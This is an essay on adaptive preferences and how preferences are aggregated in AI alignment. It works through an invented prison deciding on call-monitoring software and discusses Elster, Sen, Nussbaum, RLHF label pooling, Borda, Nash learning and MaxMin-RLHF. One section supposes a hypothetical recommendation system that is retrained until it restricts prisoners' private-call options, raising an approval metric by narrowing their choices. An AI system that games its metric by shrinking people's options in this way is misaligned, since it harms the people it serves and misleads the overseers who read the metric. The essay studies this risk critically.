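The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term in *Sour Grapes* (1982). In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. He dislikes them only because he is sure he cannot have them, so his dislike is a poor reason for keeping them from him. Yet someone who judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants would see no loss in doing so.

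Other changes of mind look the same as adaptation on a survey. Suppose a prisoner who objected to monitoring last year now accepts it. He may have learned that it does him no harm, or deliberately trained himself to stop minding, as the Stoics advised. He may wrongly believe that nobody reads the transcripts, or the prison may have won him over with a publicity campaign. He has adapted in Elster's sense only if his wants changed without his intending it, to relieve the frustration of wanting something out of reach.

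Elster thought people adapt because constant frustration is hard to live with, not because their adapting benefits the institution that confines them. A prison benefits when prisoners stop wanting private calls, but its managers may not have tried to make them content.

Elster offered two ways to detect adaptation. If a person wants to do something and knows he is free not to do it, the want did not come from necessity. A prisoner who chooses a monitored line over a private one meets this condition, but a prisoner with only a monitored line does not. For people without that freedom, Elster accepted the weaker evidence that they want many other things they cannot have. The men at Jackson complained about their pay and the prison, which is some evidence that they had not lowered all their wants to fit it.

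He proposed the other test more tentatively. Confinement may weaken a preference, but it should not reverse it. In his example, a free man would rather be free than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside, he ranks being a guard first, freedom second and being a prisoner last. By this test, a prisoner who preferred private calls at home and now doesn't care either way may have deliberately accepted monitoring, but one who now prefers monitored calls has probably adapted.

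The test can mislead because circumstances change along with preferences. A man whose cellmate forces him to hand over his phone code has a reason to want monitoring that he did not have at home. A reversed preference is therefore a good reason to ask him why.

### When satisfaction falls as life improves

Elster was arguing against utilitarians, who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. He imagined that the Industrial Revolution had raised British workers' wants faster than their means. They would have been less satisfied than before, though none would have chosen to go back. A utilitarian would then have to call industrialization a mistake. Elster thought gaining wants of one's own could be worth some frustration.

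He cited a study of American soldiers that found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. But he admitted a gap in his argument. The soldiers may have developed unrealistic hopes rather than higher wants, and a utilitarian could reasonably ignore frustration that comes from a false belief.

The economist Amartya Sen made a related argument about families in which women get less food and medical care than men. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), he wrote that inequalities often survive "by making allies out of the deprived". People who take pleasure in small mercies spare themselves disappointment, so their lack of protest is poor evidence that they have been treated fairly. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Sen also wrote that feasibility affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not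 to get".

Sen therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on how women felt. He calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's. The managers of the invented prison could likewise check whether prisoners have stopped discussing illnesses or legal cases by phone, whatever the prisoners say about the software. The managers would need to ask prisoners or their families, since searching recorded calls would extend the surveillance.

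Researchers should not assume that every deprived group has adapted. In 2005, husbands and wives in Uganda played experimental games about managing household money. *Cooperative conflicts and gender relations* (Jackson, 2013) used the results to question Sen's emphasis on women's low perception of their own welfare.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum draws on interviews in India. One woman, Jayamma, worked at a brick kiln where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. She did not protest, because she thought this was how things would always be. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to question their conditions. Afterwards they were far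 more discontented and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. But they were happy with the improvements and would not have gone back. A government that tracked only satisfaction with living conditions might have cancelled the programme.

To judge such cases, Nussbaum starts from a list of things that everyone should be able to do or be, and uses people's informed desires as a limited check on it. She rejects two extremes. One treats all existing preferences as equally good guides to policy, which would leave Jayamma's wages unchanged because she accepts them. The other ignores what people want and relies on an independent theory of what is good for them, so it would not matter whether the women in Andhra Pradesh welcomed the changes.

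### Adaptation as a sensible bargain

A simpler possible explanation of what happened in Andhra Pradesh is that the women wanted clean water all along but did not know they could get it from the government. In that case they needed information, and there was nothing wrong with their preferences. Jayamma may also have judged correctly that complaining would achieve nothing.

The philosopher Serene Khader defended a more respectful view of adaptation in a 2011 book. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of the book, explains that Khader sees oppressed people as agents who choose reasonably among limited options. For Khader, an adaptive preference is a problem because it does not lead to a flourishing life, not because it shows that a person cannot think for herself.

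Some philosophers would narrow the term "adaptive preference" further. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* discusses a mother who cannot feed her daughter and sees that the girl's survival depends on a marriage to a man with money. Many writers would follow Khader's classification and call the mother's choice an adaptive preference. The article instead treats it as a forced trade-off and reserves the term for psychological traits. The distinction matters in practice because the mother needs food, and raising her expectations would not provide any.

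The label can also silence poor and confined people, because it gives others a reason not to listen to them. Reformers who dislike the software can say that prisoners who accept it have been beaten down, and managers who want it can say that prisoners who object have grown used to violence and forgotten what safety is like. People also apply the label unevenly. The 200 staff may have grown so used to working short-handed that they can no longer imagine keeping order without software, but nobody suggests their answers are suspect.

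Nussbaum answers a similar charge, that feminists who challenge women's existing preferences are brainwashing them. She argues that tradition and intimidation can weaken even people's desire for basic liberties, so a government that never questions preferences may serve democracy badly. Her argument is a good reason to investigate a person's answer, but it does not entitle the investigator to replace that answer with her own.

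Many people do not see someone who has adapted to a bad situation as unfree. *Adaptive Preferences* reports a survey that asked members of the public about a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often thought she had adapted, and tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and true to who she was. They were judging a story about someone else, so the survey is weak evidence of what such women really want. But it suggests that managers who call a prisoner's view adaptive should not expect everyone to agree that it counts for less.

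The fairest approach is to treat adaptation as a hypothesis about a particular answer and to test objections to the software the same way as acceptance.

### Three meanings of "I accept it"

A prisoner who says he accepts monitoring may sincerely approve of it, may think it is the best of bad options, or may have lowered his expectations. For each case, the table gives invented values for the three kinds of call.

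| What he means | No call | Monitored call | Private call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere approval | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Best of bad options | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Lowered expectations, now | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Lowered expectations, after time with a private line | 0 | 2 | 3 |

In every row, a monitored call is worth 2 more than no call. If the prison has only a monitored line, the Bradley–Terry formula therefore predicts that all these prisoners will phone equally often. Researchers can't tell them apart by checking their phone records or asking whether they accept monitoring.

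People can sincerely approve of something for unselfish reasons. Sen distinguishes people's own well-being from the other goals they pursue. For example, a prisoner who dislikes being overheard may still want monitoring because it protects a frightened cellmate.

### Asking again under different conditions

The survey team can learn more by changing a prisoner's options and repeating the question. The easiest way is to describe a hypothetical option. An interviewer could ask which line he would use if the prison added a private one for numbers it had already checked. A prisoner who saw monitoring as the best of bad options will usually choose the private line at once. One who still chooses the monitored line may approve of monitoring, or he may think a private line is too unlikely to consider.

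How a survey describes an option may influence the answer. Asking about preferences helps to form them, as Kanwal and Tran point out in *Constructive Alignment* (2026). For instance, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment if they hear how many patients survive it rather than how many die. The survey team should vary its wording at random and describe options with more monitoring as well as less, so that prisoners cannot guess which answer it wants.

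A stronger test is to let prisoners refuse without losing anything, by opening a real private line at the same price and with the same hours. This gives them the freedom that Elster's first test requires, but only if they believe the line is private. The test also needs time, because someone who has not had a private conversation for ten years may not miss having them until he has had a few.

Opening the line creates an obligation, because closing it when the test ends would take away something the managers had taught prisoners to want. Before opening it, the managers should either be prepared to keep it or warn prisoners that it is temporary.

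The team can also ask again after release, when people have other ways to phone, but by then their needs have changed too. A man who wanted monitoring because other prisoners stole his phone code no longer has that problem. The interviewer should ask both what he would choose today and what he now thinks he should have had in prison.

People who return to prison provide unusual evidence of whether confinement shapes their answers. Elster separated learning from habituation partly by asking whether a preference changes back when the person's situation does. If someone accepted monitoring in prison, rejected it at home and accepts it again when he returns, confinement is probably affecting his answer. If he still rejects it back in prison, he may have learned something outside.

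| What happens when the team asks again | What it suggests | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| He prefers a private line as soon as he hears about it | He had accepted the best of bad options | Whether he would use the line if it existed |
| He comes to prefer it after weeks of access | His expectations had been low | Whether he had simply distrusted the offer at first |
| He prefers monitoring although refusing costs nothing | He approves of monitoring | Whether he believes the other line is private |
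| He changes his mind only after release | Something about prison affected his answer | Whether that was fear, low expectations or a need for protection |
| He still approves after release | His approval was sincere | What people who are never released think |

### A test in the invented prison

Suppose an outside body finds 200 prisoners who say in confidence that they accept monitoring. It tells them all about a possible private line, and 45% say they would prefer it. It then picks 100 of the 200 at random to get the line, while the other 100 wait. It also gives the line to some prisoners who object to monitoring, so that officers cannot infer a prisoner's opinion from his access. Everyone can still use the monitored line.

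| Share who prefer a private line | The 100 who get it | The 100 who wait |
|---|---|---|
| After hearing a description | 45 | 45 |
| Twelve weeks later | 70 | 50 |

The managers began with 200 prisoners who accepted monitoring. The description alone showed that nearly half of them had accepted it only because they had nothing better. That share rose by another 5 points among those who waited, perhaps because the first interview had started them thinking. It rose by 25 points among those who got the line, so access seems to account for 20 of those points. With 100 prisoners in each group, the 95 per cent interval for that difference is about 7 to 33 points.

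Some of the 20-point difference may come from prisoners who had lowered their expectations, and some from prisoners who did not trust the offer of the line until they used it. The outside body could tell these groups apart by asking each man at the start whether he expected the line to appear and to be private. If most of those who changed their minds had trusted the offer from the beginning, distrust would not explain the change.

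After twelve weeks, 30 of the 100 prisoners with access to the private line still do not prefer it. They are the managers' best evidence of approval, although a few may be indifferent, distrust the line or need longer to change their minds. The managers could fairly report that about 30 per cent of the prisoners who said they accepted monitoring still wanted it when they had a choice.

The other prisoners' answers are still useful. Those who saw monitoring as the best of bad options would rather have monitored calls than none, so removing the phones to spare them surveillance would leave them worse off. They need a better option, and those with low expectations need some time to get used to it. Whether any of these answers should count for less when the answers are added up is a separate question.

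### Why approval rises when options shrink

Alignment researchers have known about adaptive preferences for some time. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel warned that people with few opportunities may come to want less, and that an AI system that follows their preferences could act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination. His warning applies to any system that learns from people with few options, and a system that can also reduce those options may do more harm.

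A prisoner might value a monitored call at 2 and a private call at 3. With both lines open, he would choose the monitored call 27 per cent of the time, but if the private line closed, he would choose it 88 per cent of the time. To get the same result with the private line open, the vendor would have to improve the monitored call until it was worth 5, which would be much harder than closing the private line.

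Training could lead an AI system to restrict people's alternatives without anyone intending it. Suppose a prison uses software to recommend which outside numbers staff should approve for private calls. The developer retrains it every month to increase the share of calls made on the monitored line, because managers read that share as a sign of acceptance. If the software recommends rejecting more numbers, prisoners will make fewer private calls and the share will rise. Training would then reinforce those recommendations. Satisfaction scores could rise too, because people judge a service partly by what they expect, and prisoners would come to expect less.

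The problem arises only if the software can affect people's options and the developer rewards it for the approval that follows. Training a transcription tool once on old recordings creates no such incentive. But a contract that depends on usage figures gives the vendor one, even if the software never learns.

### Models in which the system changes what people want

The standard preference model treats a person's rewards as fixed. Kanwal and Tran describe an alternative developed by Micah Carroll and colleagues, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, in which the AI system's actions can change a person's preferences. The developer then has to decide which version of the person should judge the result. According to Kanwal and Tran, methods that learn from demonstrations favour a person's earlier preferences, while RLHF favours judgements made after using the system. In a prison, those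 later judgements come from people who have had more time to adapt.

Under one cautious rule in Carroll's model, the AI system acts only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might have. Inaction always meets this standard, so it may often be the only option the rule allows.

Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how AI systems may change preferences. A system should not set a person's immediate wants against his deeper values or make his factual beliefs less accurate. The person should endorse the outcome at the end. When the system is unsure what he wants, it should keep his options open. They also limit the total amount of influence. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences expected at time t with the system and those expected under a baseline, such as no intervention. The designers then require that

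Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

where T is the end of the period and B is the most influence they will allow. They also cap Δ at each step.

This limit can give the wrong result in a prison. Suppose a new prisoner values a private call 1 point more than a monitored one, and prison life alone would reduce this gap to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 over three years. If monitoring software leaves that decline unchanged, Δ is 0 every year and the software passes. A chatbot that tells prisoners about their rights might keep the gap at 1. Its yearly differences from the baseline would be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, totaling 1.5, so it would fail if B were 1. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when existing preferences already reflect structural harm.

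Requiring a person to endorse the outcome has a similar weakness, because a prisoner who has fully adapted will endorse it. Keeping options open is a more useful rule here because the managers can follow it before they know which prisoners approve of monitoring and which have given up hoping for anything else.

At Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled personal assistants that learn their users' values and pull them back towards those they held in the past. If we leave out the influence of other people and random change, a user's values V and the assistant's estimate of them M develop as follows:

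V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E − V(t))

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

E is the set of values that suit the user's surroundings, and w is how quickly he learns from them. α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate.

Suppose a man leaves prison expecting no privacy, scored as 0, while people outside expect a normal amount, scored as 1. If w is 0.2 and he has no assistant, his expectations reach 0.67 after five months. If he has an assistant that learned his values while he was in prison, with α at 0.5 and λ at 0.1, they reach only 0.33 in the same time. The assistant slows his recovery by acting on what he used to want. Tomašev and colleagues recommend assistants that adapt as their users change.

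That would help him after release but could harm him in prison. The model measures utility by how closely a person's values match E. If E describes a prison where nobody has privacy, a prisoner who stops wanting privacy counts as having learned, and his utility rises. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical prescriptions and that resisting social processes may sometimes be morally necessary. Their model can therefore help predict how values will change, but someone still has to decide whether the surroundings should shape them.

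### Care-home residents and others who need help to decide

Some people with few options also have trouble understanding them. A care-home resident with dementia may be unable to follow an explanation of a room sensor and may also be afraid to annoy the staff who want to install it. A prisoner with a learning disability may face both problems too.

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, changed the debate about how to help people with disabilities. Under Article 12, they have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them access to the support they need to use it. In supported decision-making, a person makes the decision herself. Someone she trusts may explain the choice in simpler words, give her more time or help others understand her gestures. Under traditional guardianship, someone else decides for her, often based on her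 best interests.

Sometimes nobody can establish what a person wants, even with a great deal of support. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention said that the "best interpretation of will and preferences" should then replace best interests as the standard. If a resident can no longer discuss the sensor, a guardian applying the best-interests standard might decide on the basis of fall statistics alone. A supporter looking for the best interpretation of her wishes would need evidence about the resident herself, such as whether she always locked the bathroom door or used to say she feared lying on the floor with nobody coming.

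The supporter could adapt the tests used for prisoners. The home could try the sensor for two weeks, then a call button and extra visits for another two. Throughout, an outside observer would note when the resident seems distressed or covers the device. Calm would be weak evidence of approval, since she may not have noticed the sensor or may have given up expecting privacy. Repeatedly covering the sensor would be a better reason to remove it than calm would be to keep it.

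The resident's past is an imperfect guide to her preferences. A woman who spent her life deferring to her husband may have left little evidence of what she wanted for herself. The supporter should record the reasons for any interpretation and revisit it when the resident's behaviour changes.

Critics, many of them psychiatrists, object that the committee went too far by rejecting guardianship altogether. They worry that people in a severe crisis could come to harm if nobody may overrule them. When Canada ratified the convention, it declared that it understood Article 12 to permit substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has raised a different problem. A person's will, meaning her deeper and more lasting commitments, can conflict with what she prefers at the moment. A resident who guarded her privacy all her life may now seem comforted by the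 sensor's light, and the phrase "will and preferences" does not settle which should count.

Supporters may also present their own opinion of what is good for her as an interpretation of her wishes. The convention requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, which should rule out a supporter employed by the home. Relatives may have conflicts too, if the sensor would let them worry less or visit less often. The standard is still an improvement for decisions like this one, because it requires the home to look for evidence about the resident before it installs anything. If she faces serious and immediate danger, the critics have a stronger case for overruling her.

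If a care home has an AI system interpret a resident's answers using her records, the system is relying on what she did under the home's rules. When staff put everyone to bed at eight, you can't tell from ten years of early nights when she would like to go to sleep. A friend who knew her before she moved in may remember that she used to stay up until midnight.

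## Weighing the answers against those of other groups

Once the managers of the invented prison know what prisoners mean by their answers, they have to weigh those answers against what the 200 staff want. Suppose they are choosing between no monitoring (A), limited monitoring of calls to numbers the prison has not checked (B) and full monitoring of every call (C). Everyone scores each option from 0 to 10. To keep the sums simple, we assume everyone within a group gives the same scores.

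| Group | A: none | B: limited | C: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 staff | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 600 prisoners who object to monitoring | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 400 other prisoners | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Mean of all 1,000 prisoners | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Assume for now that all these scores are honest.

### Three rules, three winners

Developers who train a reward model usually pool every label they have, whoever gave it. Suppose staff score the options each time they review a batch of alerts, and have given 10,000 labels in all, while each prisoner has filled in one form. If L is the number of labels from a group and s(x) is the group's mean score for option x, then

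pooled score(x) = Σ L s(x) / Σ L

Full monitoring wins with (10,000 × 9 + 1,000 × 3) / 11,000 = 8.45. Limited monitoring gets 6.82 and no monitoring 2.45.

To count each person once, the managers would replace the number of labels with the number of people, n:

headcount score(x) = Σ n s(x) / Σ n

The option of no monitoring now scores highest, at (200 × 2 + 1,000 × 7) / 1,200 = 6.17, compared with 5.33 for limited monitoring and 4.00 for full monitoring.

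The managers could instead protect whichever group does worse, by choosing the option with the highest

worst-off score(x) = the lower of the two groups' mean scores

This is 2 for no monitoring, 5 for limited monitoring and 3 for full monitoring, so limited monitoring wins.

Pooling and the headcount are both weighted sums. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, write the general form as Σ w u(x), where u is a person's utility and the weights w add up to 1. Under the headcount, everyone's weight is 1/1,200. Under pooling, a staff member's weight is 50/11,000 and a prisoner's is 1/11,000. A prisoner counts for one fiftieth of an officer because officers use the software every day, not because anyone at the prison decided on that ratio.

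*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) concludes from controlled preference data that a single objective fitted to people who disagree will systematically underserve minority groups. Prisoners are five sixths of the people in this example but supply one eleventh of the labels, so they are a minority in the training data.

Counting everyone equally still requires a decision about how much weight to give strong feelings. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages the preferences of m stakeholders as (1/m) Σ u, after scaling each person's preferences to the same length. Scaling stops people from gaining influence by exaggerating, but it also removes real differences in how much they care. If the managers rescaled each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, limited monitoring would win with 0.54,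 against 0.50 for each of the other options. The objectors' strong dislike of full monitoring would count no more than the other prisoners' mild preference for it.

### What comparisons leave out

Most preference data consist of comparisons, which do not record strength of feeling at all. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey what follows from this using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences. If a developer has unlimited data and can give every option its own reward, Bradley–Terry training ranks the options exactly as the Borda rule would. Borda, an eighteenth-century voting rule, scores an option by its average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative:

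Borda(x) = average over y of P(x preferred to y)

In the prison, 600 objectors rank no monitoring first and full monitoring last. The other 600 people, 400 prisoners and 200 staff, rank the options in the opposite order. Every comparison between two options splits evenly, so all three tie, although adding up everyone's scores put no monitoring well ahead. If a single objector hides his view, full monitoring wins.

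Whoever writes the list of options can also change the result. Suppose the managers add full monitoring with a longer recorded warning, which everybody ranks just below ordinary full monitoring. If an option gets one point each time someone ranks it above another, ordinary full monitoring now has 2,400 points, while no monitoring and limited monitoring have 1,800 each, even though nobody has changed their mind about the original three. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-copies as a weakness that Bradley–Terry training shares with Borda. One remedy they discuss is to give less weight to options that closely resemble others.

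They also describe Nash learning from human feedback, which works from the comparisons without first turning them into rewards. It looks for the policy π with the best chance of winning against its toughest rival π′:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

Among rules that use one anonymous comparison from each person, Nash learning has close to the best possible guarantee against welfare loss. Researchers measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average welfare available to the average under the chosen policy. But Nash learning cannot account for how strongly people feel if nobody recorded it. In the prison, the same tie arises, and if full monitoring wins, the ratio for these scores is 6.17 / 4.00 = 1.54.

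One comparison per person is not enough to apply the worst-off rule either, because a population that barely cares can produce the same totals as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these populations apart, under fairly mild conditions. Response times may also reveal how strongly people feel, but a prisoner who hesitates before ticking "full monitoring" may be wondering whether it is safe to object.

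### Equal weight, or weight by what people have at stake

The all-affected principle holds that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces it to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". By this principle, the managers' count of 1,200 people is too small because it omits the relatives who take the calls and anyone a prisoner threatens or defrauds by phone. Those victims may have the best reason to want monitoring.

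Once the managers have settled who is affected, the simplest approach is to give each person's answer equal weight. According to *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making*, political theorists widely consider equal weight for each person's opinion the defining feature of democracy. The paper cites the political scientist Robert Dahl's appeal to the intrinsically equal worth of human beings. In a prison, equal weights also prevent managers from choosing weights that produce the result they want.

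Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that people's power over a decision should instead be proportional to their stakes, meaning how much the decision affects their interests. They think equal votes are fair in national elections because citizens' stakes are roughly equal there. Where stakes are plainly unequal, equal votes let people with little at stake overrule those whose lives the decision will change.

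They support this with a theorem about majority voting. In a choice between x and y, give person i a vote with the weight

| f(I(x)) − f(I(y)) |

where I measures how well an option serves that person's interests and f can give priority to people who are badly off. If everyone votes according to their interests, the weighted majority always picks the option with the higher total of f(I). It therefore cannot go round in circles, as simple majorities sometimes do.

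If f leaves the scores as they are, an objector's vote between no monitoring and full monitoring has a weight of 9 − 1 = 8. Each other prisoner's vote has a weight of 2, and each staff member's vote has a weight of 7. No monitoring wins by 600 × 8 = 4,800 to 400 × 2 + 200 × 7 = 2,200. With equal votes, the two options would have tied. The margin of 2,600 equals the difference between the two options' total scores in the headcount, because both methods add up the same interests.

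Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also want votes weighted by how much a decision affects each person, but they reject extra weight for the badly off. They argue that people disagree about justice, and that a voting system that builds in one view of it takes that question away from the voters. They also object that, on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's account, two equally well-off people would have equal stakes even if the decision hardly touched one of them. This objection does not fit the formula above, which measures the change a decision makes to each person. Their argument about disagreement is stronger, since somebody has to choose f before anyone votes.

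Another proposal, by Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect them. A prisoner could use most of his on decisions about the telephones. Angell and Huseby reply with the example of a Frenchman and a Swede who each fall in love with someone in Australia. Under the proposal, the Frenchman would get less say than the Swede over Australian border rules because France is more powerful and he already has more influence over the world, even though the rules affect both equally.

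An officer who hates the software can look for another job, but a prisoner can only voice his objections, so there is a case for giving his views more weight. Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat the ability to leave as a form of power that can make others listen. They suggest that easier divorce may have improved how couples negotiate, especially for women who had less than their share of power in the marriage. *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) goes further and argues that being able to make voluntary agreements can sometimes be enough to satisfy the all-affected principle.

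The managers should be careful not to count a lack of alternatives twice. An objector scores full monitoring at 1 partly because he has no other phone, so an average of scores already reflects this. Extra weight makes more sense for votes and comparisons, which do not record how much he stands to lose. Someone other than the managers would then have to estimate the stakes, perhaps from how often people phone home and whether they could use another line.

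### Giving prisoners less say because of their offences

Some people think prisoners should count for less, or not at all, because of what they did. Courts have tested this view most thoroughly in voting rights cases.

John Hirst was serving a life sentence for manslaughter in England when he challenged the law that barred convicted prisoners from voting. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights held by 12 votes to five that the ban violated the right to free elections, according to Legislationline's *ECtHR Case-Law Hirst v. the UK (2005)*. The ban affected about 48,000 other prisoners.

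According to the judgment on BAILII, a database of British and Irish law, the British government said the ban punished crime and encouraged civic responsibility. Earlier governments had believed that a conviction took away a prisoner's moral authority to vote. Latvia's government, which intervened in the case, wanted to stop serious offenders from helping to elect people with links to criminal groups.

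The court accepted that punishment and civic responsibility could be legitimate aims. But it held that prisoners keep their rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, except the right to liberty, and that states must justify any further restriction, for example on security grounds. The British ban applied to prisoners serving anything from one day to life, with no clear link between a person's offence and the loss of the vote. The court did not rule out disqualifying particular people, such as someone who had seriously abused a public position. Law and Pluralism's *Joint dissenting opinion of Judges Wildhaber, Costa, Lorenzen, Kovler and Jebens* points out that the article on elections sets no condition about who may vote, beyond requiring that the people can freely express their opinion.

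Canada's Supreme Court had divided even more closely in 2002, when it struck down, by 5–4, a law that denied the vote to prisoners serving two years or more. The majority said that excluding them would "lose an important means of teaching them democratic values and social responsibility", as quoted by the Prison Policy Initiative. The dissenters considered a temporary loss of the vote a reasonable limit, according to Canadian Course Readings' *Sauvé v. Canada (Chief Electoral Officer), 2002*. Wydrzynski, who reports the vote count in *Sauvé v. Canada*, also quotes Shawn Howard of the Canadian Justice Foundation, who complained that the ruling helped erase the line between law-abiding citizens and criminals.

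Not all of these arguments apply to a survey about prison telephones. The claim about moral authority is harder to defend there, because monitoring affects a prisoner's daily life far more directly than most elections do. It also cannot apply to people awaiting trial, whom the British ban did not cover. Brighouse and Fleurbaey similarly argue that, in elections, offenders may forfeit some rights of citizenship but keep a stake in many political decisions, so taking away their vote is usually unjustified.

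Latvia's concern is more serious here. A prisoner who plans to threaten a witness by phone has an obvious reason to give "no monitoring" a score of 9. Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable version of the all-affected principle excludes interests in harming others, so the managers could disregard his score without disregarding him in general. They usually can't tell from a form why someone objects, but they can check how many such objectors it would take to change the result. "No monitoring" would still win the headcount if fewer than 250 of the 600 objectors had criminal reasons. Otherwise, it would tie with limited monitoring or lose to it.

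Reducing every prisoner's weight is much cruder, because it also penalizes a man who wants to speak privately to his daughter. If each prisoner counted half as much as a staff member, no monitoring would tie with limited monitoring. If each counted less than a fifth as much, full monitoring would win. Pooling the labels gave each prisoner a fiftieth of a staff member's weight, so a developer can accidentally reduce prisoners' influence more than many opponents of prisoners' rights would openly propose.

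### What happens when objectors hide

So far everyone has answered honestly. Now suppose that some of the 600 objectors are afraid to object, so they copy the other prisoners' scores of 4 for no monitoring, 5 for limited monitoring and 6 for full monitoring. The table lists each set of scores in that order.

| What the objectors do | Prisoners' reported means | Headcount scores | Headcount picks | Worst-off scores | Worst-off rule picks |
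|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answer honestly | 7, 5, 3 | 6.17, 5.33, 4.00 | None | 2, 5, 3 | Limited |
| Half hide | 5.5, 5, 4.5 | 4.92, 5.33, 5.25 | Limited | 2, 5, 4.5 | Limited |
| All hide | 4, 5, 6 | 3.67, 5.33, 6.50 | Full | 2, 5, 6 | Full |

The headcount rule stops choosing no monitoring once more than 200 objectors hide their objections, and it switches to full monitoring once more than 320 do. The worst-off rule is steadier and chooses full monitoring only when more than 400 do. But if all the objectors hide their objections, both rules choose full monitoring, the option prisoners like least. The managers would then report an average score of 6.50, while the true average would be 4.00.

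Changing the weights cannot correct the result in the last row, because staff and prisoners now both appear to prefer full monitoring. That option wins whether each prisoner counts as much as a tenth of an officer or a hundred officers.

If half the prisoners who object hide their objections, counting each prisoner as more than two staff members could restore the result that honest answers would have given. But the managers would need to know that half the objectors were hiding their views. If those 300 forms were sincere, the extra weight would overturn the right result.

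Weighting votes by what each voter has at stake can make hidden objections more damaging. Suppose an outside body works out that the choice between full monitoring and no monitoring matters 8 points to each objector, and gives each objector's vote that weight. If 300 objectors then vote for full monitoring out of fear, each false vote also counts for 8. Full monitoring beats no monitoring by 4,600 to 2,400 and limited monitoring by 2,000 to 1,200. If the same 300 people hid their objections, adding up everyone's scores without weights would have chosen limited monitoring. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that once the weights are set, voters do best by voting sincerely. That holds when voters care only about the outcome, but a frightened prisoner also cares what happens to him because of his vote.

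### Discounting answers given under pressure

Pressure on the people who answered may be a reason to give their answers less weight. An election official should not count a ballot that someone marked at gunpoint, and a prison should not benefit from fear that it caused. Some welfare economists similarly set aside choices that people made under the influence of addiction.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that preferences alone cannot show which choices to exclude. The data look the same whether a person puts career before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure. To "launder" the preferences, or correct them for such distortions, a researcher has to judge which influences are acceptable on grounds other than the preferences themselves.

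Discounting answers given under pressure creates another problem. If the managers halve the weight of every prisoner's answer because all prisoners live under some pressure, the option of no monitoring falls from first place to a tie with limited monitoring, even if everyone has answered honestly. Managers who frightened prisoners more would have a reason to give the prisoners' answers less weight, and could end up with more freedom to install what they liked.

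The managers could avoid that by fixing the prisoners' total weight at 1,000 and discounting only some of the answers, but then they must decide which ones. Suppose half of the objectors hide their objections, and the managers discard the form of anyone who reports feeling pressure. The 300 who object openly may also be the only ones willing to report pressure. If so, discarding their forms leaves 700 prisoners who all appear to prefer full monitoring.

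If the managers could instead find and discard the 300 false forms while keeping the prisoners' total weight at 1,000, the option of no monitoring would win by 5.45 to 5.33. If they let the total weight fall, limited monitoring would win by 5.44 to 5.22. So even knowing exactly who had lied would not help unless the managers also kept the group from losing influence.

The managers would do better to correct the answers than the weights. If randomised response had shown that 60 per cent of prisoners object, the managers could give 60 per cent of prisoners the scores of open objectors, and recover means of 7, 5 and 3. This relies on a guess that hidden objectors feel as strongly as open ones. Prisoners whose acceptance is sincere but resigned have not hidden anything, so the managers would need the re-asking tests for them instead.

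### Training for the worst-served group

Several alignment methods try to protect groups that averaging neglects. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trains a separate reward model for each group and then looks for the AI policy π that does best for the group with the lowest average reward:

max over π of [min over groups of R(π) − β KL(π, π₀)]

R is a group's average reward. The last term, scaled by β, penalizes moving too far from the original model π₀. Without the penalty, this is the rule that selected limited monitoring in the prison.

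*Projection Optimization* (2025) shows that the max-min rule is the limiting case of a wider family. A standard way to write such a family, with weights w that add up to 1, is

M(x) = (Σ w s(x)^p)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average. Lower values give low scores more weight, and as p falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest score matters. With the two groups weighted by size, the prison would choose no monitoring when p is 1. When p is −1, it would choose limited monitoring, by 5.25 to 4.94. The developer who sets p therefore decides how far the staff's interests can be sacrificed for the other group's.

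*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) does without a separate reward model and adjusts the weights during training, raising them for whichever group the model currently serves worst. It aims at

min over models of max over groups of loss

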